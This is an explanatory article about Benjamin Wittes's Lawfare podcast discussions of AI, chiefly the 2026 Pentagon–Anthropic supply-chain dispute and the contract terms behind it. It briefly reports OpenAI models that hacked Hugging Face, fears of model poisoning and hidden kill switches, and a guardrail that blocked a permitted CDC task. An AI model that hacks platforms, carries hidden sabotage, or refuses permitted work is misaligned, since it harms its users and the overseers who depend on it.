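# Benjamin Wittes on AI and National Security on the Lawfare Podcast and Rational Security

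## Where does Wittes discuss AI and national security, and how can his own views be identified?

Benjamin Wittes is the editor in chief of Lawfare, a publication on national security law, and a senior fellow in Governance Studies at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. He has written several books and writes a Lawfare column called The Situation. He talks about artificial intelligence on two audio shows that Lawfare produces, the Lawfare Podcast and Rational Security. AI usually comes up as part of a story about national security or law, such as a lawsuit against the government, a drone strike in Ukraine or the sale of computer chips to China. His role differs between the two shows, and so does how much of his own opinion he gives.

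### Interviewer and panelist

The Lawfare Podcast, whose episodes also carry the title Lawfare Daily, is an interview show. Lawfare wrote on an older version of its podcast page that its staff "interview policymakers, scholars, journalists, analysts, and each other." Wittes is one of several hosts, so an AI episode on the feed may not be his. For instance, the law professor Jack Goldsmith interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in the episode *The Coming Wave*.

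Wittes mostly asks questions when he has an outside guest. In Lawfare's *Jim Baker on AI and Counterintelligence*, he questions Baker, a former FBI general counsel, about a series of essays Baker was then writing for Lawfare. In Lawfare's *John Allen and Darrell West on Artificial Intelligence*, he interviews Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and West, who headed its Governance Studies program, about their book on AI policy. Both episodes mainly present the guests' views.

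Wittes's conversations with colleagues are looser, and in 2026 he had six in under six weeks about one dispute. The Defense Department had moved to label Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026), recorded live on March 2, covers the law behind that step. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and Lawfare editor, did most of the explaining, but Wittes argued a good deal as well as asking questions.

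Anthropic then sued, and Wittes followed the case mainly on The Trials of the Trump Administration, a Friday livestream about litigation that Lawfare also releases as a podcast. He chairs its panel of senior editors. Wittes, Anderson and colleagues (2026) discussed the complaint in *The Trials of the Trump Administration, March 13*, and Wittes, Bower and colleagues (2026) discussed the government's response a week later in *The Trials of the Trump Administration, March 20*. On March 24, a court heard Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a government action while a case runs. Wittes, Klonick and colleagues (2026) scheduled a debrief for that evening, *A Hearing on Anthropic's Preliminary Injunction Motion*, which Lawfare put on the podcast feed. The judge granted the injunction, which was among the topics of Lawfare's *The Trials of the Trump Administration,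 March 27*. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause enforcement of the designation while it reviewed the matter. Wittes, Columbus and colleagues (2026) discussed that setback in *The Trials of the Trump Administration, April 10*.

*Rational Security* is a weekly roundtable that Lawfare has run since 2015. Scott R. Anderson, a Lawfare senior editor, now hosts it. He and a few colleagues usually discuss three news stories, each under a punning title, and finish with "object lessons," which are recommendations or small personal enthusiasms. Wittes used to be a regular co-host and still comes back often. Lawfare's *The "Scoot Over" Edition* bills him as "co-host emeritus."

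Rational Security is a worse written source for Wittes's views than the Lawfare Podcast, even though its panelists are there to argue. Lawfare publishes notes on the topics of each panel but no transcript, and the notes on each story end with questions for the panel. In August 2026, the panel discussed a Russian drone that killed people without a human directing the strike. Lawfare's notes for that episode, *The “Cooking With Gas!” Edition*, include the question "what does it mean for the laws of war?", but the answers are only in the audio.

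The notes occasionally attribute a position to a speaker. In *The “Ten Years, Still Off-Key” Edition* (Anderson, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each former co-host brought a topic to mark the show's tenth anniversary. According to Lawfare's summary, Wittes insisted that people were still not talking enough about Russian drone incursions in Eastern Europe. That is usable as a paraphrase of his view on Russia, but not on AI.

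The table lists episodes in which Wittes took part and AI was a subject. Rational Security episodes are listed by release date, and the 2026 Lawfare Podcast conversations are listed by the date of the live event. Lawfare released the March 2 recording the next morning and usually adds the Friday livestreams to the podcast feed the following Monday.

| Date | Show | Wittes's role | Other speakers | AI topic | Written record |
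|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lawfare Podcast | Interviewer | Jim Baker | AI and counterintelligence | Description |
| 2020 | Lawfare Podcast | Interviewer | John Allen, Darrell West | How to govern AI | Description |
| March 2, 2026 | Lawfare Podcast | Interviewer, arguing freely | Alan Rozenshtein | Anthropic's designation | Full transcript |
| March 13, 2026 | Lawfare Podcast | Chair | Scott R. Anderson, Eric Columbus, Roger Parloff, Kate Klonick | Anthropic's lawsuit | Description |
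| March 20, 2026 | Lawfare Podcast | Chair | Molly Roberts, Anna Bower, Columbus, Parloff, Klonick | The government's response | Description |
| March 24, 2026 | Lawfare Podcast | Chair | Klonick, Roberts, Parloff | The injunction hearing | Description |
| March 27, 2026 | Lawfare Podcast | Chair | Roberts, Bower, Parloff | The injunction | Description |
| April 10, 2026 | Lawfare Podcast | Chair | Roberts, Columbus, Parloff | The D.C. Circuit's refusal | Description |
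| July 31, 2026 | Rational Security | Panelist | Anderson, Tyler McBrien, Anastasiia Lapatina, Kevin Frazier | OpenAI models that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face | Episode notes |
| August 27, 2026 | Rational Security | Panelist | Anderson, Julia Curlee, Alex Zerden | The autonomous Russian drone strike | Episode notes |
| November 2026 | Rational Security | Panelist | Anderson, Parloff, Curlee | Nvidia and chip exports to China | Episode notes |

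The three panels at the bottom of the table are Lawfare's *The “Hugging Ukraine” Edition*, *The “All Takin’ and No Givin’” Edition*, which includes the drone discussion by Anderson, Curlee and colleagues (2026), and "Nightmare on Pennsylvania Avenue." A fourth panel, which Wittes joined in early December 2026, is a marginal case. It was about a summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, and the episode notes mention chip export controls only in passing, as one strain on the trade truce with China.

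### Reading the March 2 transcript

The March 2 conversation has a full transcript, so it best shows how to attribute a view to Wittes and where doing so can go wrong. Rozenshtein had been explaining why the military might not want its contractors telling it how to use their tools. Wittes pushed back, beginning with "I do think that" and going on to say that "software vendors and software as a service vendors are different from other vendors." His reason was that the buyer of a fighter jet decides how to use it, while the buyer of software gets a license on the company's terms. This counts as his view because he stated it in the first person and argued for it.

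Wittes then asked why Anthropic's position was any different from Microsoft's restricting what a customer may do with Word. Rozenshtein replied that vendors impose conditions all the time and that the government is free to refuse them. Interviewers put positions to guests to hear the reply, so the question alone would show only that Wittes thought the comparison worth testing. But it suggests the same view as the claim he had just made, which makes it useful evidence of the answer he favored.

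Wittes sometimes signals that he is giving his own view. He said "I wanna just assert" before comparing the government's treatment of Anthropic with its earlier treatment of Harvard University. A moment later he began a statement with "My instinct looking at this is," which also marks a view as his own, but a slightly more tentative one.

Other passages are easier to misread. Near the end, Wittes asked why a contract dispute was the wrong way to settle the rules for military AI. He introduced this as a point from an earlier article by Rozenshtein that he wanted Rozenshtein to flesh out, so the question's premise does not necessarily reflect Wittes's own view. At another point, he acted out the advice that lawyers for OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, might have given their client. In that speech, "you" means OpenAI and "we" means the Defense Department, which he imagined typing a request to OpenAI's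 chatbot, ChatGPT. Wittes also says "Right" a great deal, often only to keep the conversation moving, so it is not always a sign of agreement.

Other people's words can also be mistaken for Wittes's views. The episode opens with a clip of Rozenshtein calling the government's position "completely insane." Early in the conversation, Rozenshtein says Wittes had said "ideology" was driving the Pentagon, but in the transcript Wittes had talked about chest-thumping and "symbolism."

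The software may have missed a word there. Lawfare warns that it generates the transcript automatically and that the transcript may contain errors. "Anthropic" appears once as "philanthropic," and "legislative history," the record of how Congress came to pass a statute, seems to have become "legitimate fish." Wittes's own lines contain errors too, such as "the he statement," which must refer to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement.

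Punctuation is the more serious problem for anyone trying to separate Wittes's claims from his questions, because the software chose where to put the question marks. One sentence about whether the Pentagon wants to build fully autonomous weapons starts as a statement and ends as a question, and readers can't tell from the text alone which he meant. The recording is more reliable when an attribution depends on a single word or his tone of voice.

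An episode description is even weaker evidence of Wittes's own views. Wittes and his colleagues list the government's response to Anthropic's suit among their topics for March 20, which shows that he chaired a discussion of it but not whether he found the response persuasive.

### Panels without Wittes

Between December 2025 and December 2026, most of Rational Security's AI discussions did not include Wittes, so it is easy to credit him with a conversation he missed. In December 2025, Anderson, Rozenshtein and Tabatabai (2025) discussed the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 AI chips to China in *The “Chestbursters Roasting on an Open Fire” Edition*. On March 12, 2026, Anderson, Roberts and colleagues (2026) discussed Anthropic's lawsuit in *The "Stop Cap" Edition*, the day before Wittes chaired a discussion of the same suit on the Lawfare Podcast. According to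 Lawfare's notes, an October 2026 panel on AI-made videos aimed at a Senate candidate in Texas consisted of Anderson, Natalie Orpett, Michael Feinberg and Molly Roberts.

Wittes was sometimes present for only the first of two discussions of a story. He was on the panel that discussed the Hugging Face hack on July 31, but Anderson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) returned to it without him two weeks later in *The "Sloop John Stamos" Edition*. Two consecutive episodes that autumn covered Nvidia's troubles, and he appeared only on the first. What the other panelists said in these discussions is evidence only of their own opinions.

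### Two connections to Anthropic

Rozenshtein, the colleague Wittes has had his fullest recorded conversation about AI with, now works for Anthropic. *Anthropic Designated as a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Wittes and Rozenshtein's notice for the March 2 event, lists Rozenshtein as an associate professor at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director. His staff page at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from the university, and a contributing editor at Lawfare.

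Neither LawAI nor Lawfare gives a starting date for Rozenshtein's new job at Anthropic. Lawfare also lists the job on the pages of older episodes, including the March one, so a reader could think he already worked there when it was recorded. The event notice suggests that he did not. During the conversation, Rozenshtein said that he liked Anthropic, knew some people there and had met some of its founders, and that he also knew and respected many people at OpenAI.

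Wittes's own connection to the company is that he uses its product. *Introducing RAGtime* (Wittes, 2026) describes a research tool that he built over several months with Claude's help. The project began with a colleague, Katherine Pompilio, who had run out of leads after finding roughly 180 immigration cases in which the government had disobeyed a court order.

Wittes guessed that the violations would leave traces in the dockets, the lists of documents filed in each case. He downloaded the docket of every federal habeas case (a challenge to someone's detention) since the start of the second Trump administration. He "trained" Claude, in his word, on the cases Pompilio had already identified and had it flag similar ones among tens of thousands of others. Most of the flagged cases were false positives, but more than 200 involved real violations, and Pompilio ended up with a list of 415.

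RAGtime grew out of that search. By June 2026 it held 1.2 million federal dockets and more than 380,000 documents from the cases, and Wittes was adding statutes, executive branch legal opinions and Lawfare's own archive. He wrote that the goal was to have an AI sort unmanageable piles of records into questions that people could review, never to have it answer research questions for them. Lawfare opened a test version in June to its roughly 10,000 financial supporters. Access is free, though users who rely on Lawfare's account with AI companies reimburse the cost of their queries.

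The work overlapped with the Anthropic dispute. Three days after the March 2 conversation, according to Lawfare, Wittes's object lesson on Rational Security was his "vibe-coding" of Lawfare's litigation tracker. Vibe-coding means writing software by describing to an AI what it should do. He later said that building RAGtime was one reason his column had stopped in early April, around the time he chaired the last of the six discussions of Anthropic.

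## Who does Wittes think should set limits on military uses of AI?

Wittes has not said which institution should decide what the military may do with AI. In his March 2 conversation with Alan Rozenshtein, he defended the narrower point that software companies normally attach conditions to their products, and that a company that does so with the Pentagon is behaving like any other vendor. Rozenshtein, not Wittes, argued that Congress should write the rules, though Wittes prompted the argument and agreed with it.

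### How the dispute began

A federal judge in the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them more latitude than its commercial customers, for instance by allowing offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human oversight. These two prohibitions are now known as the red lines.

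In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI signed deals with the same maximum value, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Rozenshtein told Wittes that the Defense Department was "clearly" fine with the red lines at first. The court record supports this, showing that the department granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions applied.

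Rozenshtein dated the quarrel too late, though. He traced it to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI and American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with Claude's help. According to the court's chronology, the Pentagon told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses," while the two sides were discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

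In its January memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, made that demand a general policy. It ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

Accounts of the Maduro episode differ. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor whose military software includes Claude, whether the raid had used its model. Anthropic calls the question routine. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, took the question as a warning that the company might cut off access. In WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, the journalist Steven Levy says Palantir volunteered the information and thought Anthropic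 expressed misgivings in reply, which Anthropic denies. In both accounts, the raid came after the fall demand, so it may have hardened the Pentagon's position but did not create it.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses." If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The bombing of Iran began within hours, with help from Anthropic's tools, as Kat Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

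### Buying software and buying a jet

Ten days before the conversation, Rozenshtein (2026) compared Anthropic to an arms maker in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. Wittes made the opposite point by contrasting the purchase of an F-16 with a software license, which he said "always comes with a long click through agreement." If so, Anthropic's red lines were an ordinary kind of license term on an unusual subject.

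Rozenshtein conceded the point about form and rejected the claim, then circulating online, that it was unprecedented for a company to impose conditions. He cared about the nature of the conditions. He said he would be very surprised if Microsoft's agreement stopped the military from using Word to plan an invasion of Iran. Wittes joked that you could only use Google Docs for that. Rozenshtein was also "very sympathetic" to the position that the military, not its contractors, should decide how to use its tools.

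Wittes's argument answers the charge that Anthropic did something outlandish. It doesn't show that a software company is the right judge of surveillance or targeting, and he didn't claim that it did.

It also leaves out how weak a license can be when the customer is the government. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a federal contractor must typically keep performing during a dispute and seek a remedy later, usually money. Prototype agreements like Anthropic's may lack even those standard procedures unless the parties write them in. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its red lines. The district court found that they were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude.

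### The Pentagon's case

Michael gave the Pentagon's side at length on a podcast that aired four days after Wittes and Rozenshtein spoke. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that his main complaint was having to negotiate uses one at a time. For example, when he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond and a target that a human operator might not be able to make out, Anthropic offered an exception. When he raised a drone swarm, it offered another. Michael said exceptions didn't work because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

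Anthropic has disputed parts of Michael's account. But if he is right about the exceptions, the two sides were closer on particular weapons than their public statements suggested, and the real disagreement was over whether the Pentagon should have to ask Anthropic for permission. Rozenshtein had suggested to Wittes that officials might never have wanted to have to call Amodei for approval.

Michael also worried about relying on a single supplier. Until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified use, and he told the podcast that he had imagined it failing or refusing during an operation. He wanted several suppliers on the same terms because, as Ma quotes him, "I need redundancy." He added that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it gave false answers or ignored instructions.

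*‘Attempted corporate murder’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that government lawyers raised a version of that last fear in court, arguing that a future software update could act as a "kill switch." Anthropic answered that it had no way to control or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael's worry about relying on one supplier is more convincing, but it is a reason to sign up more suppliers, and the Pentagon promptly did so.

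In his best argument, quoted by Lawfare, Wittes called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" because Congress passes laws, agencies follow them, and no company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed." The difficulty is that the law now permits so much. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI allows surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address." Rozenshtein, though sympathetic to military control, had written that "lawful" covers far more than it used to and that he didn't trust this administration to stay even within those limits. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because it believed that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that mistakes could be grave.

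Wittes and Rozenshtein agreed that the government should simply have declined Anthropic's terms. Wittes said it could use an exit clause, if the contract had one, or let the contract run out. At a hearing three weeks later, Judge Rita Lin likewise said that the Pentagon could just stop using Claude. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Leaving would be slow because Claude was deeply embedded in classified systems, but the Pentagon chose to leave anyway and gave itself six months.

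### Posturing or a real use?

The timing puzzled Wittes. Hegseth and Trump had picked a fight with an American defense contractor the day before going to war with Iran, so he inferred that "they must have cared about this a lot." Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had posted on February 26 that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses that Anthropic prohibited. Wittes asked whether the fight was chest-thumping, or whether the department wanted to do something that Anthropic would not let Claude help with.

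Rozenshtein thought it could be both. He put a lot of weight on pique and a desire to dominate, and said that with this administration "you can never rule out personality driven decision making." He also thought the principle that contractors should not set military policy played a part. He thought the military might really want some uses that Anthropic would refuse, because so much depends on how one defines "fully autonomous" and "unlawful surveillance." The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the military, he noted, and much of its surveillance is lawful.

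Two remarks in Michael's podcast interview later that week support the idea that the Pentagon had real uses in mind, and both are in tension with Parnell's denial. Michael wanted a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real," and he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people."

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, however, concluded that the government had punished Anthropic to make a public example of it. The two findings are compatible. The Pentagon seems to have had practical reasons for demanding the new terms, while the severity of its response was largely symbolic, as Wittes suspected.

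### OpenAI's contract and xAI's offer

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the designation and said it had kept the same two red lines, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. Wittes asked what anyone knew about the contract. The clauses published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow "all lawful purposes." They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control." They also bar "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing surveillance law. Rozenshtein objected that this is "not a red line" because the limits only restate the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

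He could think of three explanations. OpenAI might have won real limits in unpublished parts of the contract. It might be misleading the public with carefully lawyered language. Or it might sincerely believe that the contract set red lines while the Pentagon believed that it did not.

Wittes doubted that OpenAI had made an innocent mistake. Its lawyers included former colleagues of Rozenshtein's from the Justice Department's National Security Division, who know what a term like "mass surveillance" can cover. Wittes found it hard to believe they had missed a loophole "big enough to drive a DOD sized drone through." More likely, he suggested, they had negotiated wording that let OpenAI say it had red lines, and had told their client privately that the Pentagon could do whatever was legal at the time. He left open whether to call that lying or spinning. Rozenshtein said this seemed most likely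 from what he had seen, but he hesitated to say so because of what it implied about OpenAI's candor. Wittes was reasoning from the lawyers' experience, as he had not seen their advice and most of the contract was secret.

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so later changes would not loosen it. As further safeguards, the company runs the models only in the cloud, behind safety software it controls, and involves staff with security clearances. Tillipman thinks the safety software may be the most meaningful protection because it could block a forbidden use as it happens, whereas a contract dispute comes months or years later. But she asks which provision would prevail if the software blocked a lawful use.

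More has come out since, without settling the matter:

- On March 2, the day of the conversation, OpenAI published an added clause under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It said that work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" could leave out surveillance that occurs as a by-product of some other task.
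- In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). OpenAI's contract cites that directive, so a rewrite would test the claim that the old standards still bind. The same order calls for contract clauses ensuring that no company can disable or degrade a national security AI system, or prevent its use. That is hard to square with safety software under OpenAI's control.
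- In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final contract has no such language. A government lawyer had first confirmed it as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

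The February 27 amendment that The Intercept obtained has a section headed "System Oversight," but the government blacked out all of it. OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement includes the red lines. Outsiders still can't check Rozenshtein's most charitable explanation, that the real limits are in the unpublished parts.

xAI's position was simpler. In Wittes's summary, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, "will absolutely do anything the government wants it to do." Rozenshtein called this perfectly coherent but advised everyone involved to think about the precedent, since no party stays in power forever. Wittes's own opinion of xAI came out in an aside. When Rozenshtein said he could imagine worse people than Anthropic building a "machine God," Wittes said, "Like Grok." The Pentagon has since made heavy use of the model. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026)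 cites a sworn statement by its chief AI officer that Grok contributed to workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

### Killing, nationalization and Congress

When Wittes asked why a contract dispute was the wrong way to make these rules, Rozenshtein replied that the dispute was the "opening shot" in a larger fight over how far to nationalize the AI industry. He seems to have meant public control in general, not only public ownership. He said elected governments were never going to sit by while a very small group of people in San Francisco built something so powerful.

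Wittes cut in with "Can it kill you?" He thought it no accident that the conflict came to a head when the Defense Department and the AI companies each claimed to be in charge of a technology that can kill, rather than over consumer protection issues such as whether an AI discriminates in real estate transactions. This claim was Wittes's own, and it is about what forces the question of control; it doesn't address who should win. It also fits only half of the dispute, since the other red line was about surveillance.

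Rozenshtein said Congress should decide. He hadn't voted for Anthropic's founders, he said, and he wasn't comfortable leaving the matter to the current Pentagon and White House either. In his article, he gives a more practical reason: if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unrestricted AI from someone else, so only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. He told Wittes that Amodei would probably feel better about accepting "all lawful uses" if Congress showed any sign of acting. Wittes said little more than "Right" while they discussed Congress, and then asked what would happen next.

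Michael also appeals to Congress, so the main disagreement is over what follows when Congress hasn't acted. He thinks the military may decide anything Congress hasn't prohibited. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has a duty to fill the gap, because the existing laws predate the technology.

Senators began trying to fill that gap in May and June 2026. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit certain military uses of AI, and several other bills would require human control over the use of force. Just Security judged it increasingly likely that the annual defense bill would include substantive rules on military AI. But none of the proposals comprehensively defines "meaningful human control," so the argument over definitions that Rozenshtein described to Wittes could arise again.

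## Why does Wittes compare the action against Anthropic to those against Harvard and the law firms?

Wittes thinks the Trump administration punished Anthropic for asserting its rights, as it had earlier punished Harvard University, several law firms and the broadcaster NPR. In his March 2 conversation with Rozenshtein, he called the cases "closely analogous" and said "we should be exactly as skeptical" of the Anthropic case as of the others. He objected to the administration using government power to stop other parties from dealing with the company, but he didn't argue that the government had to keep buying Claude.

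The cases are less alike than "closely analogous" suggests. Wittes himself said that Harvard, the law firms and NPR had exercised First Amendment rights, while Anthropic had asserted rights under a contract. He also noted that the government had used money against Harvard but was going after Anthropic's business relationships. Rozenshtein replied that this was also about money.

Rozenshtein agreed that the cases were comparable but thought the law firms were the closer match, because the government was treating Anthropic as persona non grata, not just withdrawing funds. President Trump had issued executive orders against the firms because of their attorneys and clients. WilmerHale, one of the firms that successfully fought back, now represents Anthropic, according to All Rise News' *Judge seems to doubt Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic is legal*.

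Wittes widened the comparison on March 27, the day after a judge first ruled for Anthropic. In his column *Dominance Play* (Wittes, 2026), he listed Harvard, the law firm Perkins Coie, former FBI director James Comey, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and others who "didn't submit" and so "had to be crushed." He reasoned that if Hegseth had only wanted AI models without a vendor's restrictions, he could have quietly taken his business elsewhere. Wittes also doubted that Anthropic's terms were holding up any actual weapon or surveillance program. He concluded that the government wanted to make it harder for everyone else to defy it, which it could do even while losing in court.

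On March 2, Wittes had left open whether the Pentagon wanted to do something Anthropic would refuse. His point about a quiet exit is strong. He gave less support for the claim that no real program was at stake, and Emil Michael's complaint about bulk data collection counts against it.

The column also strengthened the weakest part of the analogy. Wittes now stressed that Anthropic had spoken publicly about the dispute and that the government had repeatedly cited the company's criticisms when it retaliated. On that account, Anthropic's case is about free speech, like those of Harvard and the law firms. Two courts later disagreed with each other about whether it was.

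### Three laws the Pentagon could use

Wittes said everybody had expected Hegseth to use the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era statute he had threatened to invoke. Rozenshtein explained that the act lets the government require a company to put government orders first and to sell the government its standard commercial products. On an extreme reading that no court has tested, the government could even require new products. Wittes summed up the act as a command-economy tool that lets the government compel you to produce something but requires it to pay you. Rozenshtein disliked the idea as policy but thought the government would have had "a pretty good legal case" for requiring Anthropic to provide the existing Claude on different terms.

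Hegseth turned to supply chain law instead. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the secretary of defense declare a supplier a supply chain risk, essentially on his own authority. He can immediately exclude it from contracts for "covered systems," which are basically national security products. As Rozenshtein paraphrased the statute, the supplier has to be an adversary whose products will sabotage, subvert or "maliciously introduce unwanted function." The secretary must send written findings to Congress but doesn't have to tell the company, which Rozenshtein thought was a drafting oversight.

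The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose relevant part is 41 U.S.C. 4713. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the statute's requirements. The head of an agency must determine in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, and can challenge the decision only in the D.C. Circuit.

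Hegseth used both section 3252 and the 2018 act. On March 2 Rozenshtein had thought the Pentagon was relying on section 3252 alone, because the 2018 act required an interagency process and 30 days' notice. But it lets an agency head act first and give notice later when national security is urgently at stake. The 2018 act also defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person," while section 3252 refers to an adversary.

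### Kaspersky and the six-month delay

After Rozenshtein described section 3252, Wittes said it sounded as if Congress had aimed the law at a foreign supplier such as Kaspersky, the Russian cybersecurity company, rather than at an American defense contractor "that you have a contract dispute with." He asked whether he was overstating the point.

Rozenshtein argued that section 3252 is aimed at foreign companies, though he conceded that the text doesn't single them out. The legislative history of section 3252 concerns threats from globalized supply chains, and that of the 2018 act concerns Kaspersky and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He also thought it would be strange for Congress to give American companies, which have due process rights, less protection under section 3252 than foreign ones get under the 2018 act. He put this argument first because judges are reluctant to second-guess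 a national security finding but can more easily rule that a law doesn't apply. Anthropic was still the only American company with the designation in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

Wittes's other two objections were about consistency. Hegseth had demanded Claude on his own terms and then called Anthropic a danger, which reminded Wittes of the joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. The Pentagon had also given itself six months to stop using the supposed threat. Wittes called the contradiction "almost the definition of arbitrary." This is also a legal argument, because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious."

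The first objection is stronger than the second. A department can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it, but it is harder to explain why the department would want to force a likely saboteur to keep supplying it.

Rozenshtein added that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Trump and Hegseth had mostly insulted Anthropic when they announced the measures, and the Pentagon had signed a deal the same day with OpenAI, which boasted of restrictions at least as tight as Anthropic's.

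### The secondary boycott

Hegseth's February 27 post also told defense contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, which Wittes likened to a secondary boycott. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are defense contractors. Rozenshtein called the order, read literally, "effectively a death sentence" for Anthropic.

Wittes asked whether the secretary could forbid contractors to deal with Kaspersky, a supplier widely considered a real risk, even in business unrelated to their defense work. He used this example to separate the question of the secretary's authority from whether Anthropic was dangerous. Rozenshtein said the secretary almost certainly could not impose such a ban. The secretary can keep Kaspersky's software out of national security products that contractors build for the military, but nothing in the statute lets him stop a contractor from,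 say, processing Kaspersky's payments.

Wittes pointed out that other laws do grant such a power, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which he said allows the government to name an entity and ban business with it. Rozenshtein answered with a closer example, a specific provision that Congress passed in the 2019 defense authorization act to keep Huawei and ZTE equipment away from government contractors. Even that provision covered companies that used the equipment and didn't stop anyone from selling to Huawei, whereas Hegseth's post would have stopped cloud companies from selling to Anthropic.

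Rozenshtein then raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts refuse to read an unclear statute as a dramatic grant of policymaking power. He thought destroying a leading American AI company over its contract terms was "a pretty major question." Wittes added that the Supreme Court's recent tariff decision had shown that the doctrine applies to presidents and to actions taken in the name of national security, which had been in some doubt.

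The government has since conceded the main point. Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, his live account of a July 30 hearing, that a Justice Department lawyer acknowledged Hegseth had no authority beyond the contracting measures in the statute. Anthropic's lawyer complained that the post was still up.

### The government's reply

On March 2 Rozenshtein imagined how a government lawyer might answer the charge of inconsistency. The lawyer might say that Claude was intolerable under the current contract, because the military might have to call Anthropic's chief executive for permission, but that removing the restrictions would remove the risk. Wittes asked where the statute mentioned intolerable contract terms. Rozenshtein admitted that it didn't and said he wasn't claiming the argument was good. Wittes said the argument wouldn't work ("that dog won't hunt").

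The government's case at the July hearing was more serious. Its lawyer, James Harlow, argued that the military can't inspect an AI model the way it can take apart a rifle. With each update, the developer could add a guardrail, a built-in restriction on what the model will do, without disclosing it. The Pentagon therefore has to trust its supplier, and Harlow said Anthropic had lost that trust. He cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, an executive's question about an ongoing military operation, the company's decision to go public, and an internal message hostile to the department's leaders. He also said a guardrail had stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using Claude for a permitted task.

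Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every frontier AI model is opaque and has guardrails, so none of this set Anthropic apart. The CDC had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had built a government version to avoid the problem. A real saboteur, he said, would promise the Pentagon anything and wouldn't pick a public fight over two restrictions. He also said the government had first warned that Anthropic might interfere with a model already in use, and changed its argument to hidden guardrails only after the company showed that it had no such control. The memo analyzing the risk was dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment.

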